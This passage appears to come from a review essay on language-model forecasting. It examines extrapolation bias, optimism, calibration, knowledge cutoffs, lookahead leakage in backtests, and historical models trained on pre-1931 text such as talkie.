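A ranking also doesn't show how strongly a forecaster expects a trend to continue. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.01 and someone who thinks it is 0.9 would put the ten stocks in the same order, so the figure of 0.91 is not a perceived ρ. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) avoided this problem by giving Qwen3-32B 12 monthly returns for a company in the S&P 500 index and asking it to predict the next one as a number. Each extra percentage point in the latest month's return raised the forecast by 0.39 percentage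 points. After further training on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, this weight changed to −0.12, in line with the tendency of returns to reverse.

Simulated data allow a cleaner test because the researcher sets the correlation between one month and the next. Chen and colleagues generated 12-month series with correlations from −0.9, where good and bad months tend to alternate, to 0.9, where they come in long runs. They asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. The weight on the latest month in its forecasts was 6.6 at a correlation of 0.9, 6.4 at zero and 5.9 at −0.9.

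These weights should have differed greatly. After a return one point above average, the expected extra return over six months is ρ + ρ² + … + ρ⁶, which is 4.2 points when ρ is 0.9, zero when ρ is 0, and −0.2 points when ρ is −0.9. Some positive weight is reasonable in all three cases, because the series had different averages and a high return suggests a high average. But even 12 values are enough to tell an alternating series from one with long runs, and GPT-4o responded to both in almost the same way. Chen and colleagues add that the model overreacts more to less persistent series, as people do. This follows from a constant response, since the same weight is a larger error where the correct weight is lower.

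### Optimism and confidence intervals

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for the expected return in the next month, with a low and a high figure that the result should pass only one time in ten. They did this for about 10,000 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. The forecasts averaged 2.2%, while returns averaged 1.4% in the data supplied and 1.1% in the month that followed. In the revised paper, they repeated the test on 485 cases and the gap was smaller, with an average forecast of 2.0% against 1.4% in the past data.

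This excess could come from a tendency to predict good outcomes or from a tendency to give high numbers. It also depends on how the data is presented. The model's forecasts were above the past average when Chen and colleagues showed it a bar chart of past returns, but below it when they showed it a line chart of prices for the same stocks, a gap of 1.76 percentage points. The optimism is therefore too unstable to count as a disposition.

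Newer models also seem optimistic about stocks. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), GPT-5.6, Claude-Fable-5 and GLM-5.3 predicted gains on 69% to 70% of tasks, while only 51% of the returns were positive. This gap doesn't by itself show optimism, because if every stock had a 51% chance of rising, an ideal forecaster making a single guess for each would predict a gain every time. Comparing average forecasts with average returns, as the GPT-4o study did, avoids this problem.

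Good forecasts should be smaller than outcomes, since they leave out the unpredictable part. In the series with ρ = 0.3, the best forecasts are typically 0.3 times the size of the outcomes, and a ratio of 0.4 would be a sign of overreaction. The same paper describes the forecasts as too small because the typical forecast was 0.37 to 0.44 times the size of the actual return. But stock returns are even less predictable than the series with ρ = 0.3, so these ratios do not show that the 2026 models are too cautious.

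GPT-4o's intervals were reasonably well calibrated. Its 80% intervals contained 76.5% of the actual returns in the February version and 69.3% in the revision. Intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past data would have contained 79% and 78%. In an older survey, company finance chiefs' 80% intervals contained only 36% of outcomes. But the finance chiefs were forecasting the whole market, so one crash could make many of their forecasts wrong at once, whereas GPT-4o was forecasting individual stocks from data in its prompt. The result shows that GPT-4o can summarise the spread of numbers it is given, but not that it judges risk better than people do in general.

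### Estimating the perceived ρ

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured the perceived ρ directly. They showed each model a graph of 40 values from the series defined above, asked for the next two values, revealed one, and repeated this for five rounds. They used 100 series for each of six values of ρ between 0 and 1. The large models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the smaller ones were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. All six date from 2023 or 2024 and were several generations old by late 2026.

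The paper's plots show that for forecasts one step ahead, the large models' perceived ρ was close to the true value throughout. The smaller models' perceived ρ was too high, especially when the true ρ was low. For forecasts five steps ahead, the large models' perceived ρ was too high in the same way.

The five-step result may overstate the problem. The correct slope for a forecast five steps ahead is ρ⁵, so Bini and colleagues take the fifth root of the measured slope to get the perceived ρ. If the true ρ is 0.2, the correct slope is only 0.0003, and a model with a slope of 0.05 would have a perceived ρ of 0.55. That looks like a serious bias, but after a value of 20, the model would predict 1 when the best forecast is nearly 0.

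Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B similar series as text, but measured overreaction by comparing each new forecast with the model's earlier forecast of the same value and checking whether upward revisions went too far. Their coefficient is zero for an ideal forecaster and negative for one that overreacts. It ranged from −0.456 at ρ = 0 to −0.260 at ρ = 1, and they conclude that the model overreacts most to the least persistent series.

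Random errors could produce nearly the same numbers without any extrapolation. A forecaster might use the correct ρ but give noisy answers. At ρ = 0 the correct forecast never changes, so every revision is noise, and the coefficient is −0.5 if the earlier and later forecasts are equally noisy. At ρ = 1 the revisions also contain real information, and the coefficient is −0.26 if the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 15 and the noise in the series has a standard deviation of 20. The perceived ρ is a better measure because random errors scatter the forecasts around the line without changing its average slope.

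### When added news makes a forecast worse

News articles are another kind of recent data. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions from forecasting platforms. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts published before the question was written.

One question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025. Without news, a model answered no, reasoning that the index was struggling to pass 6,000 with little time left. After reading about "record highs" and analysts' targets of 6,100, it answered yes and was wrong. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias. In their example of rumour anchoring, the question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model first answered no, citing precedent and obstacles to the policy,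 but wrongly switched to yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely.

Single misses like these are weak evidence that the model gave the news too much weight, especially since record highs are a real sign that an index may rise further. If the model did overreact, its forecasts across many questions would move further after news than the outcomes justified.

The paper's Brier scores can't be used as that evidence, because some are inconsistent with its accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities agreed with its yes/no answers, each correct answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average would be at most 0.34. The prompt calls for an answer and a confidence, but the scoring formula requires the probability of yes, so confidence in a "no" answer may have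 been scored as the probability of yes.

Accuracy is a safer measure, and news changed it little overall, from 63.7% to 62.2% on average across the four models. GPT-5 improved from 62.7% to 66%, or five more correct answers out of 150, and the other three got worse. Accuracy on finance questions, the source of the recency example, rose from 47% to 59%, while accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 63% to 49%. With only 25 questions per subject, these changes are uncertain. News can also mislead a model for reasons unrelated to recency. On a question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, a model given news excerpts took the name to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show.

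Researchers could test the effect of recency directly by giving the model the same articles with different dates. A similar test for rumours would keep the claim fixed and change only whether the article presents it as speculation or as an official decision.

### Why a model might overreact

Overreaction to a series of numbers has at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned a human habit from financial writing, it may tend to continue any sequence in its prompt, or its forecast may be reasonable when the process behind the numbers is unknown.

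A reasonable estimate of ρ can look biased when the series is short. Suppose a forecaster expects from experience that ρ is usually about 0.8, give or take 0.3, and the values in a new series give an estimate of 0.3. Weighting the two by their precision gives about 0.53 after 12 values, 0.40 after 40 and 0.31 after 400. An overestimate that arises this way should shrink as the series gets longer and disappear if the prompt states the true ρ.

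The evidence mostly counts against this explanation. GPT-4o hardly adjusted to the simulated series, and doubling the history in the stock contests from 12 to 24 weeks lowered Chen and colleagues' index of extrapolation only from 38.0 to 33.2. When Bini and colleagues told the large models the formula of the series and that ρ was between 0 and 1, the models' one-step forecasts became more biased. But the decisive test would combine a long series with a stated value of ρ, and neither study did this.

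A researcher can test whether the excess weight on recent data comes from financial writing by keeping the numbers and changing their label. When Chen and colleagues relabelled stock returns as changes in companies' cash flows, the weights stayed almost the same. This suggests that the pattern is not specific to share prices, but cash flows are also a financial subject, so relabelling the numbers as river levels or unnamed measurements would be a stronger test.

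GPT-4o's forecasts also differ from people's in ways that simple copying would not predict. People in the stock contests reacted more to losses than to gains, while GPT-4o reacted more to gains in the latest week. Showing returns in bar charts, rather than showing price charts, made people's forecasts less optimistic but GPT-4o's more optimistic.

Gao and colleagues argue that the bias is stored in the model's parameters, because further training removed it and instructions did not. Instructions still changed the stock forecasts considerably. A warning about extrapolation reduced the weight on the latest month from 0.39 to 0.23, while telling the model to be a "sophisticated rational investor" raised it to 0.43. The further training used about 30,000 examples of ideal forecasts for the simulated series and reduced the overreaction on such series to a level that chance could explain. Those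 examples could have corrected a copied habit, but they also taught the model what kind of series to expect and how to answer with less random error, so removing the bias this way does not show where it came from.

The most informative experiment would give the same long series to a base model and its post-trained version, under financial and neutral labels, with and without the true ρ. If the models put too much weight on recent data only under financial labels, that would suggest habits learned from financial text. If they did so under every label, even when the prompt included ρ, a general tendency to continue sequences would be the better explanation. Any difference between the two versions would show how much post-training contributed.

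## The knowledge cutoff and the model's sense of the date

The date a model's training text ends can distort its forecasts in two ways. A model whose text ends in December 2023 may still treat 2023 as the present when asked for a forecast in December 2026, which tends to make the forecast worse. If the question is about an event from 2022, its training text may already contain the answer. This is called lookahead leakage, and it makes the model's forecasts look better than they are.

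A model that thinks the date is earlier than it is can overestimate the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, and readers may mistake this error for optimism. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and the question is whether it will happen by the end of 2030. In December 2026 four years remain, so the probability is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A model that counts from December 2023 allows seven years and gets 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The wrong date raises forecasts of unwelcome events too, which optimism would not do. The answers to the question and its reverse would also still add up to 100%, which distinguishes the error from a habit of saying yes.

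### Two measures of a model's current year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the year that models treat as the present in two ways. For the associative year, they gave a model prompts such as "In 1960 there", one for each year from 1950 to 2050, and recorded how likely it was to continue with "was" or "were" rather than "is", "are" or "will". The associative year is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms. The declarative year is the average of the years a model gives in response to ten prompts for the current year, such as a request for a story that starts with it.

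The associative year was a good guide to when a base model's training text ended. Across 13 base models with cutoffs between 2020 and 2023, it missed the true cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which looks for the date of the documents that a model predicts best (those with the lowest perplexity), missed by 2.71 years. The associative year was too early for eight models, right for four and too late for one, with a mean signed error of about −8 months. One plausible reason for the early estimates is that people keep writing about any period for years afterwards, so the training text has little about the last months before the cutoff.

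Van Adrichem and colleagues could check where the associative year comes from in the OLMo2 family of models because its training data is public. OLMo2 models are trained first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. In samples of each collection, the researchers counted the verbs that follow the exact phrase "In [year] there" and how often each year appears in a sentence with each tense. They then applied the definition of the associative year to these counts.

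| | First stage of training | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of years and tenses in a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

Both models moved two years later during the second stage, and both counts moved in the same direction. Since the comparison follows each model through its training, differences in size or design can't explain the change.

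The declarative year comes instead from post-training. Before post-training, OLMo2-1B's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 to all ten. When the researchers added a constant to all the years in the post-training examples, the declarative year moved by almost exactly that amount.

Telling a model the date changes its declarative year much more than its associative year. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2-1B with the current year in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They then ran 351 trials, giving the model a different current year from 1900 to 2250 in each. The declarative year matched the prompt in 94.6% of trials, and the associative year matched it in 1.7% (six trials). Those six matches may be coincidental, because the associative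 year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the model was told.

The size of the split varies between models. With the year in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B always gave the right declarative year but matched the associative year in only 1.1% of trials. The larger Qwen3.5-27B matched the associative year in 53.3%. The study included none of the leading commercial models.

A model told the correct date might still forecast as if it were earlier. This is a reasonable inference, but Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test it, since they studied verbs and stated dates rather than forecasts. A researcher could test it by giving the model the date and asking some questions with the deadline "by the end of 2030" and others with "within the next four years". A model that counts from an earlier year should give higher probabilities when the deadline is "by the end of 2030".

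### Why instructions do not stop leakage

In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as of some earlier date. Leakage can occur even if the question itself never appears in the training text. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contain both a news story and later articles about the market's reaction, so a model learns the event and its outcome together. Its example is a July 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak, whose share price then soared. The example is imperfect because the headline says that Kodak "triples", which would suggest a rise to any reader.

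The usual precaution is to tell the model to ignore what happened after a chosen date. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) points out that an instruction to use only information from before 2016 works only if the model can tell which of its information is from before 2016.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this precaution in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They wrote multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated facts, including US economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. For example, one question was about US inflation in June 2023, with the options 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. To measure knowledge, they left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and they gave rate rises, cuts and holds equal weight. Under this scoring, GPT-5 got 76%, compared with about 27% for guessing.

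In another version, each option also stated whether the model knew the value or was guessing. GPT-5 chose "I know" for only 38% of facts, yet it answered 61% of the others correctly when asked for the value alone. A forecaster who is 60% sure of a figure can fairly decline to say "I know", so this need not be a failure of self-knowledge. But it does mean that removing the facts a model claims to know will not remove the leakage.

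The researchers then added a date to a version that asked for predictions: "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date." GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed. The instruction changed how the model labelled its answers but barely changed the answers themselves.

### The fake date tests

Multiple-choice questions about single facts measure recall. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether later knowledge affects an actual forecast by comparing two prompts with the same economic figures but different dates.

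In one example, the first prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, and lists the real figures from that time: a Federal Reserve interest rate of 3.0%, economic growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. The model must forecast the interest rate one year ahead without using any knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from these figures. The second prompt keeps the figures and the restriction but changes the date to February 15, 2030, and moves the dates of the figures and the forecast to match.

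A forecaster who obeyed the ban would work both times from the same three numbers and general economics learned before mid-2002, so the two sets of forecasts should look alike. A model that draws on training data about what happened in 2005 and 2006 can do so only in the first prompt, because it has no such data for 2030.

The model's explanation is a poor substitute for this comparison. For the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 Instruct forecast a rate of 5.0%, citing the rate rises of 1994 and 1999. The Federal Reserve raised the rate to 5% in May 2006. The model may have remembered this or reached 5% by reasoning, and its explanation would show no sign of recall in either case.

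Eliseev and Seleznev ran the test on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. For each of three US series (the interest rate, inflation and economic growth), they used 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025 and collected 100 answers to each prompt. All three models failed on all three series, with p-values no higher than 0.00008 after a strict correction for the number of dates.

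The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. With the figures for November 2008 (growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%), every model gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one. The models mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession under the real date, but gave more weight to the risk of rising inflation under the fake one. With the figures for May 2021, all three models forecast faster growth under the real date because they treated the economy as recovering from the pandemic.

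A model could also fail because it responds to dates in some harmless way. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the ban to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varying the supposed current date up to 2035. The forecasts shifted, and Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but in most cases the shifts were much smaller than the gaps between real and fake dates. Large differences also remained when they compared Qwen3's forecasts with those for fake dates in the same month of the year.

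A harder problem is that the ban starts three years before the supposed current date, in November 2005 for the 2008 example. Kimi-K2 often broke the rule by mentioning the rate cuts and financial stress of the years between, but any real forecaster in November 2008 would have known about them. Eliseev and Seleznev found almost no direct references to events after the forecast date in the answers they read for November 2008 and May 2021. A model that fails this test has therefore used forbidden knowledge, but not necessarily knowledge of the outcome.

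### What changed between the two versions of the paper

A second test closes the gap by banning only knowledge from after the supposed current date. The January 2026 version of the paper describes this test, but Eliseev and Seleznev did not run it then, because they could interpret the result only if a model had passed the first test, and none had. That version reports only lookahead bias. For the March version, they ran the second test on the same three models, and all three failed this one too. They concluded that the models had lookahead bias, context bias or both.

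Context bias comes from background information that the prompt does not supply. In the second test, a model told that it is May 2021 may legitimately use information about the pandemic, and should forecast a rebound. A model given the same figures for 2030 has no such information about the preceding months. Even a model that follows its instructions perfectly could therefore fail the second test. The result still matters for backtests, because a model forecasting the real future will often have little information about the months just before the forecast. Its accuracy on past dates will overstate its accuracy without that information.

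The two versions are compatible, and the March wording is safer. There is direct evidence of both biases. In the second test, the models' answers for May 2021 referred to the pandemic, which was allowed. But Qwen3, forecasting inflation as of August 2008, cited the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, which had not happened yet. Neither test can show how much each bias contributed to the gaps.

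### Why a drop in accuracy after the cutoff is ambiguous

Earlier research looked for effects of time by comparing a model's accuracy on questions about different periods. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice forecasting questions, such as which range President Biden's approval rating would fall in on a given day. GPT-4o correctly answered 62% of the questions about the period before its release and 39% of those about July and August 2024. Many models were also more accurate on questions from several years before their release than on questions from the 20 months just before it. Zhu and colleagues called this "nostalgia bias" and concluded that models favour older knowledge.

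The evidence does not establish that conclusion. The researchers counted from each model's release date, but training text usually ends months earlier, so the model could not have read the answers to some questions from the last 20 months. Older events have also had more time to accumulate coverage. Either fact, or a change in the questions' difficulty, could produce the pattern in a model with no preference for the past.

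Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that forecasting performance can drop even where leakage is impossible. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. For four of the five, the advantage over the human crowd's forecast was significantly larger on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. A standard contamination check would have flagged these models. The researchers attribute the difference to models legitimately having more information about the world near their cutoff, which then goes out of date.

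They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leakage from this effect. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Without leakage, the earlier score might still have been 0.12, if the model knew more about that period, or it might have been 0.20, in which case leakage accounts for the whole difference. More questions would make the 0.12 estimate more precise but would not show what the score would have been without leakage. By the same reasoning, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage.

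Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to add the missing information. If the cutoff is known, a researcher can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. A researcher can also compare the model with a similar one whose training data could not have included any of the outcomes. If the first model's error rises by 0.08 after its cutoff and the second model's rises by 0.05 over the same questions, the estimated leakage is 0.03. This comparison works only if the two models' legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate.

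Both methods detected leakage that the researchers had planted in test models. In leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models whose scores had dropped. They could have missed small effects, partly because there may be little text about the last months before a cutoff, which would make the jump less sharp.

### What partial memory does to scores and biases

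Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull towards the outcome. If h is the forecast the model would make honestly, o the outcome and w the strength of the pull from 0 to 1, the actual forecast is

f = (1 − w)h + wo.

It follows that f − o = (1 − w)(h − o), so the signed error is multiplied by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². If the honest forecast for an event that happened is 40%, its Brier score is 0.36. A pull of one half raises the forecast to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. Partial memory can therefore greatly improve a model's backtest score even if the model can't recite any of the answers.

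For anyone studying the model itself, the effect of leakage on signed error is the greater concern. If a model's forecasts would average 12 points too high without leakage, and memory moves each one halfway to the actual outcome, they will appear to average only 6 points too high. Leakage can also create a bias where there was none. A forecaster that gives 50% to every event, when half of them happen, has an average signed error of zero. If newspapers covered only the events that happened, the same partial memory would raise the forecasts for those events to 75% and leave the others at 50%. The forecasts would then average 12.5 points too high, and the model would appear to favour yes.

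### Models trained one year at a time

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to train a model only on text from before the events it will forecast. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two series of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each model starts from the previous year's version and learns from one more year of text.

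To check whether text from after the cutoffs had leaked into the training data, researchers asked the ChronoGPT models to complete a list of American presidents. The models got 77 of 78 names right for presidents who took office before the cutoffs. For later inaugurations they got 4 of 78 right, all of them Donald Trump's return in 2025. The training data of those four models already covered his first term, and his was the most recent name in the prompt's list, so repetition is enough to explain their answers. For other events after the cutoffs, such as the Brexit referendum and the release of ChatGPT, the models got none of 76 right.

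He and colleagues then used the models to predict the next day's stock returns from news headlines. A language model turned each headline into a list of numbers rather than a forecast in words, and a separate statistical model, fitted only to earlier months, used those numbers to predict the return. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's average return by its variability. From 2008 to 2023, the ratio was 4.80 for ChronoBERT and 4.92 for ChronoGPT, using only versions trained on text from before the year being predicted. It was 4.90 for Llama 3.1, whose training text ran to December 2023. The researchers concluded that lookahead bias was modest in this application.

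The conclusion is reasonable for that design. Llama was about five times the size of ChronoGPT and better at understanding language, so it should have done better even without leakage, but it didn't. Later ChronoGPT models, which had read text from after the events, also generally did no better than the models from the right year. But these small models may have retained too little of that text for leakage to help. Qian and colleagues tested three families of date-limited models, including a version of ChronoGPT, on their economic facts and found accuracy near chance on both sides of the cutoff.

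Other evidence from small models points the other way. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained from scratch with a cutoff between 2013 and 2024. In its test of financial forecasts, the setup with lookahead differed from the leak-free one with a t-statistic of 10.65, far beyond what chance would produce, and the paper calls lookahead bias a real concern. He and colleagues say that the size of the bias depends on the model and the application, so their result gives little reassurance about a large model that states its own forecast of a famous event, such as the 2008 recession.

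### What cutoff effects reveal about training text

A model's mistakes about time are evidence about its training text, but they do not all point to the same date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B, and Qian and colleagues tested Llama 3.3-70B, which has the same stated cutoff.

| Measure | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff stated by the developer | Both | December 2023 |
| Verb tense after a year and month | Llama 3.1-8B | April 2023 |
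| End of claims to know economic facts | Llama 3.3-70B | Early 2023 |
| Verb tense after a year | Llama 3.1-8B | 2022 |
| End of accuracy on economic facts | Llama 3.3-70B | Mid-2021 |
| Date of the documents predicted best | Llama 3.1-8B | May 2019 |

The differences make sense if each measure depends on a different kind of text. A model can learn which tense goes with 2022 from any sentence about that year, but to recall one month's inflation rate, it probably needs the figure to appear many times in its training text. Accuracy that ends in mid-2021 suggests that later figures appeared too rarely for the model to retain them, and the training text may have continued past that date. If such a model forecast 2023 as though the inflation of 2022 had never happened, the likely cause would be sparse training text about 2022 rather than optimism about prices.

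The knowledge cutoff also has a large effect on apparent skill. Among the facts that GPT-5 said it did not know, it answered 75% correctly within the period its knowledge covered and 33% after it. A backtest using only the earlier facts would have made GPT-5 look very good at forecasting. To measure foresight, researchers need events whose outcomes appeared after the model's training text ended. ForecastBench gets them by waiting for questions to resolve. Researchers don't have to wait if they use models with much older cutoffs, including some whose text ends in 1930, because decades of later outcomes are already on record.

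## Forecasts from models trained only on old texts

The language model talkie learned almost entirely from English text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because later works were still under copyright in the United States. Knowing roughly what text the model learned from makes its forecasts easier to interpret.

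The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports some of talkie's predictions. For 2026, the model described a Europe of a billion people (the real figure is about 750 million), crossed by iron railways, with steamships taking ten days between London and New York. It answered no to a question about a second world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe and named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as pairs that might start a conflict.

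The war forecast was wrong, but war may still have looked unlikely on the evidence available in 1930. The reply could be evidence about talkie's training text, about what people expected in 1930, or about the model. It supports a conclusion about the training text only if it reflects the whole collection rather than chance or the later chat training. It supports a conclusion about past opinion only if the surviving texts also represent what people thought. It supports a conclusion about the model only if some other model trained on the same texts would have answered differently.

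### From a reply to the training text

The Decoder's examples are single replies, which may not be typical. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested talkie before its release, reports asking the chat version "what year is it?" 100 times. The median answer was about 1860. In one conversation it named James Buchanan as the current president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor.

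Different forecasts may therefore draw on text from different decades. The war reply mentions 1914–1918, so it must rest partly on text from the last years before the cutoff. The steamship reply seems to rest on much older text. It forecasts a ten-day Atlantic crossing in 2026, which would have been fast in the 1850s but slow in 1930, when the fastest liners took under five days.

The mix of dates in the training text probably doesn't explain the early median. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) expect talkie's collection to contain more text from later decades, because book publication increased. The chat training is a more likely cause. Levine and colleagues first trained the base model on questions and answers from reference books such as cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing manuals, including an etiquette guide from 1859. According to Breen, the chat version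 is closer to "the late Victorian parlor", even though the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s.

Stating a date in the prompt helps a model's reply fit that date, but not completely. Underwood and colleagues asked models to write passages for particular dates between 1831 and 1930, and trained a classifier to estimate each passage's date from its prose. On average, the classifier dated the chat version's passages 12.6 years too late. A researcher who wants a forecast from 1930 should therefore state the date and check that the reply fits it.

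Modern models shaped the chat version too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's replies for how well they followed instructions, and training favoured the higher-rated ones. This raised the average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Levine and colleagues then trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in listicles after this process.

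This makes the tone of the war reply hard to interpret. The reply ended by saying that peace depends on a "multitude of factors, none of which can safely be neglected", which could be the caution of a 1920s editorial or the kind of balanced answer that a modern judge rewards. To help settle this, a researcher could have the base model continue a sentence such as "Another war between the great powers is" several hundred times and count how many continuations predict a war. If the base model's continuations expressed doubt about a war as often as the chat version's replies, the chat training would not be needed to explain the doubt.

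### From the training text to past opinion

Even if most of the base model's continuations expressed doubt that a war would come, that would not show that most people in 1930 doubted it. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Thierry Poibeau distinguishes claims about texts, about public discourse and about populations. He argues that historical models represent surviving archives, which depend on who could write, what kinds of texts they wrote and what later generations preserved.

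Breen asked 70 copies of the model talkie for their profession, age and place of residence. The people described in the answers were overwhelmingly male and often lived in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Underwood and colleagues warn that published writing disproportionately records elite experience. A mill worker's expectations about war would appear there mainly if someone else wrote them down. Talkie is also a poor guide to what Germans or Japanese expected, because its training text is almost all in English.

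People also publish things for reasons other than to say what they expect. A politician who wrote in 1929 that nations were tired of war may have been promoting a treaty, and a newspaper may have printed a general's warning to sell copies. A model can learn from such texts how often each view appeared in print, but not how many readers shared it.

### Later text in the training data

Some text from after 1930 got into talkie's training data. This can happen when a library catalogue gives the wrong date, or when a later edition of an old book adds a new introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but the 7-billion-parameter version still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

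The reply therefore cast doubt on a war that the model's training text partly described. Leaked knowledge pulls a forecast towards the true outcome, so it can't explain this error. It might explain the more accurate parts of the reply, such as the mention of China and Japan, since Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. But 1920s newspapers also covered the tension between the two countries. When training text is imperfectly filtered, successful predictions are harder to interpret than failures.

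Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested whether talkie could answer questions about events after its training cutoff. They asked it about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025, and another model judged the answers. The chat version gave the right year and a correct further detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 later ones. It gave a correct further detail, with or without the right year, for 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones. Leakage therefore seems rare, but the test can miss some of it, because a model that can't recall most events from before its cutoff may also fail to recall later events that appeared in its training text.

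Luo and colleagues also traced leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff. The model contained information about Czechoslovakia becoming a republic in 1918, and an early version contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They found likely sources in two long-running series, *Mineral Resources of the United States* and the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The catalogue dated every volume to the year its series began (1882 and 1789, respectively), so the date filter let the later volumes through.

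### How surprising later events are

Levine and colleagues also measured how improbable talkie finds descriptions of real events. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the "On This Day" feature of the *New York Times*. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. The measure, called surprisingness, is

surprisingness = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes,

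where a byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. Each additional bit halves the probability of the whole description.

The average for each decade rises after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. For talkie's base model, the average was 1.138 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.605 for later ones. For a 100-byte description, the difference is about 47 bits, which makes a description of a later event roughly 100 trillion times less probable.

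A natural explanation for the rise and plateau is that text from 1930 helps to predict the next decade or two and then stops being useful. Leakage could also contribute to this shape. The later facts that Levine and colleagues noticed in the model are mostly about the 1930s and 1940s, so leaked text may have lowered surprisingness in those decades. The model would then appear to have predicted events that its training text described.

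Vocabulary affects the measure too. A sentence containing "NATO" will be improbable to a model whose training text lacks the acronym, even if the model predicts a Western military alliance. Luo and colleagues' version also includes the year of the event, and text from before 1931 seldom mentions a year such as 1964. The enormous ratio above therefore can't be read as talkie's estimate of how unlikely the events were.

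Comparing sentences that use the same words for different outcomes would come closer to measuring a forecast. "Japan invades China" and "China invades Japan" have the same length and vocabulary. If a model gave the first sentence, which came true, 5 bits less total surprise, it would be assigning that sentence 2⁵, or 32, times the probability of the second. Many such pairs could show whether a model assigns higher probability to what happened, provided that the researchers also tested for leakage. Even then, a sentence might get a higher probability because similar sentences are common in the training text, so the ratio would not directly estimate the odds of an invasion.

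### The modern twin

To separate the effect of the old text from that of the model's design, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, a collection of recent web text. According to the developers' notes on Hugging Face (account talkie-lm), the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation. Differences between the two base models should therefore come from their training text, apart from some random variation between training runs.

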